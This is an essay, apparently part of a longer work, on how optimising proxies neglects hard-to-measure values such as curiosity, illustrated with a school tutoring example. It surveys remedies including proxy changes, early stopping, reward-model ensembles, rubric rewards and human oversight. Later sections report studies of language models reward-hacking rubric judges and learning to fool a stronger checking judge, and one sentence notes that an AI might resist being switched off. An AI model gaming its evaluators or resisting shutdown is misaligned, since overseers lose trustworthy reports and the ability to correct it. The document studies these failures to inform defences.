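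A different reply to the critics is that neural networks can learn from examples what nobody has defined, as in the backflip experiment. When Christian suggested that the same method might one day work for "kindness", Jan Leike, one of the researchers, agreed that this was the whole point. Recto connects this to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that people give a word its meaning by using it. That view helps explain why nobody can write down the exact conditions for kindness, although almost anyone can give examples.

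Language models also weaken Nguyen's point that written comments on essays are hard to combine. They were hard to combine because nobody had time to read thousands of them. A language model converts each comment into long lists of numbers that keep much more of the wording than a letter grade does, and can then summarise them all. Turning something into numbers therefore need not reduce it to a score, though the comments still lack whatever the teacher and student never wrote down.

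A single loss or reward guides a network's training, however rich the lists of numbers inside it are. A network could contain a detailed representation of whether a film is emotionally moving and still learn to recommend whatever keeps people watching. Critics who say AI cannot represent subtle things, and defenders who say it plainly can, are often arguing about the network when the problem is in the training objective.

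### How well do people judge without numbers?

If mathematics were the main cause of neglect, people who relied on their own judgement should do better. Psychologists have compared professionals' judgement with formulas for decades, mostly by testing which predicts more accurately. For example, a psychiatrist might read a patient's file and predict whether the patient will relapse, while a statistical formula makes the same prediction by combining facts from that file.

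In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues combined the results of 136 such studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, but substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, spanning 56 years, and also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

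Research on these comparisons suggests that people are good at gathering information but worse at combining it. One reason could be inconsistency. Suppose a formula's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with actual outcomes. A psychiatrist weighs the facts as the formula does, but mood and tiredness add random errors with a third of the variance of the formula's predictions. This inconsistency alone lowers the psychiatrist's correlation to $0.5 \times \sqrt{3/4} \approx 0.43$.

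These results do not show that formulas overlook less than people do. To compare two predictions, researchers need a recorded outcome, such as a relapse or an arrest. The studies therefore cover only what people can measure, and do not test whether the psychiatrist noticed that a patient was lonely. Accuracy can also mislead when the outcome is a poor proxy, as cost was for the care-management algorithm.

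That case also shows how measurement can expose neglect. Doctors did little to correct the algorithm's choices, and researchers found the problem by counting the illnesses of Black and White patients with the same score. A doctor who saw a few patients a day could hardly have noticed an average difference of one condition. Nguyen agrees that measurement can help, calling public data a powerful tool against bias and corruption. He adds that trusting local experts can allow corruption, and recommends using numbers and judgement to check each other.

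### The habits of researchers

Machine learning may favour what can be measured because of what its researchers choose to value. To test this, Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's leading conferences. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes how they analysed more than 3,500 sentences and recorded which values each paper promoted. Two people annotated 40% of the papers to check how well their annotations agreed.

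Performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of the papers according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), which cites a 2021 version of the study. Other common values included efficiency, novelty and generalisation (whether a method also works on new data). Papers rarely stated such values openly. *Metaethical Perspectives* also describes a feedback loop in which researchers see performance rewarded and then aim their next project at it.

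The sample suits a study of influence, because researchers imitate the papers they cite, but it doesn't represent everything the field does. Papers about making programs work can be expected to discuss how well they work, as papers on bridge design presumably do. Showing that this habit causes neglect would require comparing research groups that use similar mathematics but value different things.

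Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems act on human values, so we might expect them to take a broader view. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers and answered the same list of questions about each. Birhane is also an author of this study, so it is not fully independent of the earlier one. The table shows some of the results and the average agreement between pairs of annotators.

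| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.54 |
| Used maximisation of utility | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Used preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Did not define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Described values "thinly", without social context | 66% | 52.8% | 0.24 |
| Treated values as unchanging | 53% | 51.0% | 0.13 |

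The last column allows for lucky agreement. If annotators agree on a share $a$ of the papers and chance alone would produce agreement on a share $c$, then

$$\kappa = \frac{a-c}{1-c}.$$

When nearly all papers get the same answer, chance agreement is high, which lowers kappa. If chance would produce 80% agreement and the annotators reach 90%, kappa is only 0.5. Birhane and colleagues' study of machine learning papers had a kappa of 0.61.

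The findings on measurability and preferences are therefore fairly solid, while those on thin descriptions and unchanging values depend heavily on who read the paper. Even the finding that 79% did not define values, which seems easy to check, has a kappa of 0.22. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the figures they list for 15 questions average about 70%. They acknowledge that their questions were hard to reduce to two or three possible answers, a problem similar to the one they criticise in other researchers' work.

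The way Smart and colleagues chose papers probably raised some of their figures. They began with four influential papers, including the one on backflips, and collected 576 later papers that cited them. Starting with the most cited, they kept 94 in which values were a central concern. All four original papers are about training AI with human preferences or feedback. Papers that cite them are likely to use preferences too, and Smart and colleagues say that maximising utility is built into this method. A sample that started from philosophy or law would give different figures.

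Researchers can also use a measure without believing that it is complete. The questionnaire defined measurable values as ones that researchers can record as data with negligible loss of precision. A team may collect preferences because it has no better option, knowing that it loses a great deal. One of the four original papers, on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, shows that the researchers knew they were using a stand-in, since it states that the method reflects the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

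Even so, the study is decent evidence of a habit. Nine percent of the papers based values on principles instead of preferences, although the same mathematics was available to everyone in the field. If the mathematics required preferences, the papers would not differ in this way.

### Five possible causes

The critics and their opponents often disagree because they have different causes in mind. When a school wants curious pupils but trains its program on test scores, any of five things could cause the program to favour scores over curiosity.

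| Possible cause | What it would mean in the school | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical form | No mathematical object can describe curiosity | Leaving curiosity out of the program's control |
| Cost of measurement | Teachers can judge curiosity, but it takes them weeks | A cheap and reliable way to judge it |
| Choice of a scalar | The program adds curiosity and test scores into one total | Keeping the two apart |
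| Optimisation pressure | The program tries a million timetables instead of ten | Searching less |
| Institutions that demand numbers | The government funds schools by their test scores | A different rule for funding |

The most useful evidence comes from cases where one of these factors changed and the others stayed the same. Retraining the care-management algorithm on the same data to predict chronic conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Both labels were single numbers, so neither mathematical form nor the use of a scalar explains the difference. Nor does the cost of measurement, because the data already included the diagnoses. That leaves the choice of label, made by people in an industry where predicting cost was normal.

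The history of land measurement gives similar evidence. Hides and acres are both numerical units, and officials could add up either. They lost information about soil and fish because they wanted a measure they could check from a distance. This suggests that the cause is institutions rather than mathematical form, though a few historical examples cannot show how often this happens.

Institutions can cause the bias without any machine learning. Nguyen describes an international report that judged countries' efforts against sex trafficking by convictions. Suppose a country has 1,000 traffickers and convicts 10% of them, or 100. If it then reduces poverty and the number of traffickers falls to 500, convicting 10% again produces only 50 convictions, and the country appears to be doing worse. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied the report, explained that it relied on convictions because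 trafficking itself is extremely hard to measure. The bias therefore came from both the institution's desire for numbers and the difficulty of measuring trafficking.

Some evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the bias in learning systems comes from the effort of measuring. The researchers with the Netflix data were willing to switch to a better measure if one existed. AI has also progressed faster on tasks that a computer can check, though money and the difficulty of the tasks may explain part of that.

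Optimisation pressure is the cause with the cleanest experimental support. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, answers got better and then worse as the search went on, although neither the proxy nor the mathematics had changed. With a perfect proxy, searching harder would have kept improving the answers, so optimisation pressure does harm only when combined with another cause, a faulty proxy.

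The proofs about the choice of a scalar are certain, but there is little practical evidence. In the Twitter audit, choosing tweets by what readers wanted to see instead of by engagement made the selection less angry. Both methods ranked tweets in a single order, so much of the harm came from the company's choice of score.

Mathematical form is the hardest cause to test, because the best evidence for it consists of arguments. People would still disagree about what fairness requires even if measurement were free and perfect, and some friendships would suffer if anyone tried to maximise them. But lawyers and philosophers also disagree about fairness in ordinary language, so formulas don't cause that disagreement. A designer can hide the disagreement inside a program, which is a good reason to be careful about who writes the formula.

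In practice the causes are hard to separate, because institutions influence what is easy to measure. Universities required grades long before anyone wanted to train a program on them, so an engineer who wants to predict student success can easily get millions of grades from decades of university records. No university kept a comparable record of which students became more curious. An engineer who wanted one would have to start collecting it today and wait years for the first results.

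## What protects values that are hard to measure?

A school that wants to protect its pupils' curiosity can act before it has good records of it, which may take years to collect. It can change its proxy measure over time, optimise it less, use several measures, describe the aim in words, or make some decisions without the score.

Suppose a tutoring program divides ten hours a week between test practice and exploration, when pupils follow up questions of their own. Families care equally about test results, which depend on practice, and curiosity, which depends on exploration. Both have diminishing returns. With $p$ hours of practice and $e$ hours of exploration, a week is worth

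$$V = 10\sqrt{p} + 10\sqrt{e}.$$

The program optimizes only the test score, so every month it moves one hour from exploration to practice. The last two columns show how fast the value rises with extra time on each activity, which is $5/\sqrt{p}$ for practice and $5/\sqrt{e}$ for exploration.

| Month | Practice | Exploration | Value of the week | Gain per extra hour of practice | Gain per extra hour of exploration |
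|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 42.4 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 44.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 42.4 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 31.6 | 1.6 | Unlimited |

### Changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the rates in the last two columns sensitivities. For the first three months, an hour of practice is worth more than an hour of exploration, so raising test scores is the right thing to do, but after that, raising them does harm.

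Their remedy is to check the world at regular intervals and build the proxy from whichever attributes have the highest sensitivity at the time. They prove that any small improvement in such a proxy also improves the true value. The school would train on test scores for three months and then stop, because by then the two sensitivities would be equal. With more than two attributes, a second version of the rule leads to the best possible state. At each check, the designers pick the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the program trades only between those two and holds everything else constant.

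The first proof assumes that the program wastes nothing. A wasteful program might destroy hours of exploration for a tiny rise in scores, and if designers have to plan for that, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. The proof also assumes that the program changes the world slowly compared with how often people check it. If the tutor moved all eight hours in the first month, exploration would be gone before anyone checked.

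Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack certain measurements, and the rule needs those same measurements. To work out the sensitivity of curiosity, the school has to measure curiosity and know how much it adds to the total value. Rough estimates may still help. If the school thought curiosity was worth half its true value, it would stop at eight hours of practice and two of exploration, and the week would be worth exactly what it was at the start. With a smaller underestimate, the week would be worth more than it was at the start.

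People often change proxies without calculating sensitivities, as researchers did when they retrained the care-management algorithm to predict illness instead of cost. Neth also defends critics who "move the goalposts" when an AI system passes a test of intelligence. The test was a proxy, and people learn what was wrong with it when a system passes without being generally intelligent. But people make changes like these only after they notice a failure.

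### Optimising less

Even if nobody knows how to improve a proxy, people can still optimize it less strongly. Economists reached a similar conclusion about teachers' bonuses for test results. The more test practice displaces work that isn't measured, the smaller the best bonus is.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied when a program should stop optimising a proxy reward. They generated many simulated worlds, such as grids that a program crosses one square at a time. They gave each world a random true reward and ten proxies for it, ranging from very similar to unrelated, then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the true reward fell from an earlier peak as the pressure increased. The worlds were tiny and their rewards random, so we can't infer from this figure how often real systems fail.

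Geometry can explain why pursuing a proxy may raise the true reward at first and lower it later. All the behaviours available to a program form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it. While the program's behaviour is inside the solid, it can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the two directions are less than 90° apart. When it reaches a face, it has to slide along it, and the new direction may lead away from the true reward.

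This gives a stopping rule. If designers know that the true reward lies within 30° of the proxy, any step within 60° of the proxy's direction is within 90° of the true reward's direction and cannot lower the true reward. The program should stop when the only steps left are at a wider angle. In experiments, early stopping prevented proxy failure every time, but it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average. Designers also need to know the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, which a school couldn't supply if it had no idea how test scores related to curiosity.

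Thomas and Uminsky mention another way to optimise less, a 2016 proposal called quantilisation, in which a program picks at random from the high-scoring options in a trusted set instead of always choosing the top one. Suppose the school has 10,000 timetables that teachers might have written, and the one with the highest predicted test scores would make pupils hate learning. A program that maximises scores chooses it every time, while one that picks at random from the top 1% chooses it once in a hundred times. The school gives up some test performance in return, and the protection depends on harmful timetables being rare in the set.

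Designers can also limit what a program may change without limiting how hard it searches. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if every attribute the proxy leaves out stays constant, a suitable proxy rises only when the true value does. The school could fix exploration at eight hours and let the program look for better exercises to fill the two hours of practice. It would miss the gain from moving to five hours of each, but exploration could not disappear. Dull exercises might still leave pupils too bored to explore well, so fixing the hours might not protect their curiosity. In general, designers would have to protect a long list of attributes, including some they haven't thought of.

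Neth's own proposal, "chill optimization", requires less knowledge. People build the best proxy they can, optimise it until things seem to be getting worse overall, then stop and try to build a better one. They need to know only whether the total is rising or falling. Neth admits that even this is hard, because effects can be delayed and things can get worse for unrelated reasons. If teachers at the school noticed a decline six months after it began, they would react in month nine, a month after exploration had ended. They would then have to work out whether the decline was caused by the program or by something else, such as a new phone game. Comparing these classes with some that didn't use the program would help, since the game would affect both.

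Someone must also have the authority to stop. Neth points out that institutions may have legal reasons to carry on and that an AI system might resist being switched off, though this problem seems easier than finding a perfect proxy.

### Using several measures

A reward model can give one bad answer a very high score by mistake, and a program that searches for high scores will tend to find that answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to prevent this by training five reward models on the same data. The models differed only in their random starting values and the order in which they saw the examples. The researchers compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$:

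- take the average, $\bar{R}$;
- take the lowest score;
- subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average, $\bar{R} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2$.

Suppose three reward models score two of the tutor's explanations. They give the first 9, 4 and 5, and the second 6, 5 and 5.5. The first has the higher average, 6 compared with 5.5, but its lowest score is 4, while the second's is 5. With $\lambda = 0.5$, subtracting the penalty for disagreement from the averages gives 3.7 for the first and 5.4 for the second. Both cautious methods therefore choose the second explanation, because only one model gave the first a high score.

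Like the earlier researchers on overoptimisation, Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement. They also ran tests with 25% of the training labels reversed, to imitate human disagreement. When a program picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, both cautious methods prevented overoptimisation. With the reversed labels, final quality was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the program's original behaviour. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

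These results are good evidence that ensembles correct errors that differ between models, but little evidence about errors the models share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when their members differed from the earliest stage of training, but some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar mistakes. For example, if five models learn from teachers' ratings of single explanations, none has any information about whether pupils become more curious over a year. They may all give similarly high scores to a full solution that leaves the pupil nothing to wonder about, in which case a penalty for disagreement won't help.

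Measures from different sources can capture more than a single measure. Thomas and Uminsky recommend using a varied set of metrics and advise against combining them into one score. They argue that people find it harder to game several measures at once. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and used seven criteria, including mentoring and quality of work. The example doesn't include evidence that the firm's work improved.

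The school could also measure library loans and the number of questions pupils ask. Each is a partial sign of curiosity, but a program that optimises them can raise both without making pupils more curious. For example, it could get more questions by explaining things badly. Neth makes the general point that a set of proxies can still leave out something that nobody can measure.

### Writing the aim in words

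Teachers who can't measure curiosity can still describe how a good tutor encourages it. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which similarly uses a fixed list of written principles to guide a model's training. In more recent methods, each question has its own list, called a *rubric*, like the marking guides that examiners use. Another AI model uses the rubric to judge answers to that question.

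Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a language model this way on questions about medicine and science:

1. A strong language model read a question and a reference answer, and wrote 7 to 20 criteria for a good answer. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The model in training wrote 16 answers to the question.
3. A judge model compared each answer with the rubric and gave it a score.
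4. Training favoured the above-average answers, as it does with verifiable rewards.

In one version, the judge marks each criterion $j$ as met ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$), and a formula combines the marks using a weight $w_j$ for each criterion:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

In another version, the judge reads the rubric and gives one overall rating.

For the tutor, a rubric for the question "Why are winters cold?" might include these criteria, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used for each label:

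| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the tilt of the Earth | Essential | 1.0 |
| Corrects the idea that the Earth is further from the Sun in winter | Important | 0.7 |
| Gives the pupil something to investigate | Important | 0.7 |
| Mentions the length of the day | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids false statements | Pitfall | 0.9 |

An answer that meets every criterion except the third scores 2.9 out of 3.6, or 0.81. The rubric includes part of what teachers mean by encouraging curiosity, and the judge can apply it to thousands of answers. Judging is also cheap, and *Autorubric* (2026) reports that it cost about $12 in a small training run of 50 steps.

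Rubrics improved results in the main experiments. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the best model trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher than one trained on a judge's direct 1-to-10 ratings. It also did 7% better on multiple-choice science questions. The smaller gain is more convincing because the science questions have right answers and can be scored without a rubric.

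A further comparison on HealthBench shows where the improvement came from. Direct ratings led to a score of 23.9%. Letting the judge see a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and using a rubric written without a reference answer raised it to 32.0%. A rubric based on a reference answer reached 35.9%, about the same as one written by people. The reference answer and the rubric each added about eight points, and together they added twelve. But a lesson meant to make pupils curious may have no agreed reference answer.

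*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys later work, including a study in which training on both rubrics and verifiable rewards beat training on either alone. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a judge with a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test, but training with the judge produced better models.

A model can exploit a rubric by fooling the judge, or by actually meeting the rubric's criteria at the expense of everything else. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model with either a weak, cheap judge or a stronger one, and had a panel of three leading AI models check the results.

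With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, among the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met half of a criterion, credited points that the answer only hinted at, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that judges can favour answers that are long, flattering or declare that they meet the criteria.

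Training with a stronger judge didn't solve the second problem. A panel of three models compared the trained model's answers to medical questions with its answers before training. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original answers for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for accuracy, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

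This is probably because 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for containing something, while only 8.6% depended on whether statements were true or on leaving something out. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead or ramble. The tutor could meet the criterion about investigation by ending every answer with "What else would you like to find out?", and pupils would soon learn to ignore it.

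This is strong evidence that values can still be neglected when words replace numbers. However, the panel consisted of AI models rather than doctors, each version of the experiment ran only once, and the link to the rubrics' wording is a correlation. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall criteria made no difference to their results, perhaps because the AI-written pitfalls were too vague. Adding more warnings may therefore not be enough.

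Several methods combine rubrics with the earlier remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some criteria at random at each step, so the model never trains on quite the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to correct faulty rubrics before training. *EvoRS* (2026) reviews methods that rewrite rubrics during training, often in response to the model's latest answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal for early stopping that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as the model learned the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked. The signal can show when a model has stopped learning from a rubric, but not what the rubric leaves out.

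Using a stronger judge for the final check isn't always safe. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a model learned to write answers that fooled both the judge used in training and the stronger one used in the final check. The model won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative writing benchmark.

### Keeping some decisions out of the score

The remaining remedy is to give people a say in ways other than through the system's objective. Thomas and Uminsky recommend gathering qualitative accounts and involving the people a system affects, as well as using varied metrics. They quote the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues that designers can't foresee everything users will experience, so they can't know in advance what to measure. For example, a pupil might say in an interview, "I used to look things up, but now I just wait for the next exercise," a change the school wouldn't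 have known to look for from test scores.

Thomas and Uminsky want affected people to help choose the measures, as well as comment on the results. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest deciding what a value means in a particular setting before deciding how to measure it. They describe simulations of bank lending in which equal approval rates for different groups looked fair but gave many disadvantaged applicants loans they couldn't repay, leaving those applicants worse off in a substantial number of simulations. Setting equal false positive rates avoided the problem. Similarly, if parents say that by curiosity they mean persisting with a hard question, counting questions would be a mistake.

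Participation can also be reduced to a number. *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?* reviews methods such as citizens' juries and assemblies, and reports the criticism that focusing narrowly on counting participants makes involvement tokenistic. For example, a school could hold six parents' meetings and record the attendance without changing anything as a result.

Thomas and Uminsky support their framework with case studies rather than trials comparing outcomes with and without it. Human judgement is most likely to protect a value when the same people can notice a problem and act on it. The expert testers of the GPT-4o update noticed a problem but couldn't stop the release. The doctors who chose patients for the care programme could have overruled the algorithm but couldn't easily see its bias. At the school, a teacher with a veto over timetables would need regular contact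 with pupils, and the head would have to accept the veto even when scores were rising.

Critics of this approach argue that people find it easier to ignore a value when it has no number. When a budget is tight, a head who can show that practice raises scores by six points has an advantage over a teacher who says that pupils seem less curious. Manheim credits measurement with making evaluation possible and improving medicine and education. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp note that people took several years to notice that facial recognition was far less accurate for darker skin. The people it failed already knew that it didn't work for them, but showing that this was a pattern required error rates for each group.

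The objection is a good reason to measure curiosity, but not necessarily to train on the measurement. A measure can be useful because it is not the target. In the 2000s, English hospitals had targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Thomas and Uminsky report that, by official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey only 69% of patients said they were. Some hospitals had made patients wait outside in ambulances, or had put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Patients may have misremembered their waits, but they had no target that would give them a reason to understate them.

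Checking is also much cheaper than training, which may need millions of scores. Suppose teachers interview 100 randomly chosen pupils each term and rate their curiosity from 1 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2. The difference between two terms' averages then has a standard error of

$$2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{100}} \approx 0.28.$$

If curiosity ratings fell by 0.2 points a term, the teachers couldn't distinguish the first term's fall from chance. After three terms the fall would be 0.6, about twice the standard error, and they would have good reason to investigate. But if the school paid teachers according to these ratings, they would have a reason to coach pupils for the interviews.
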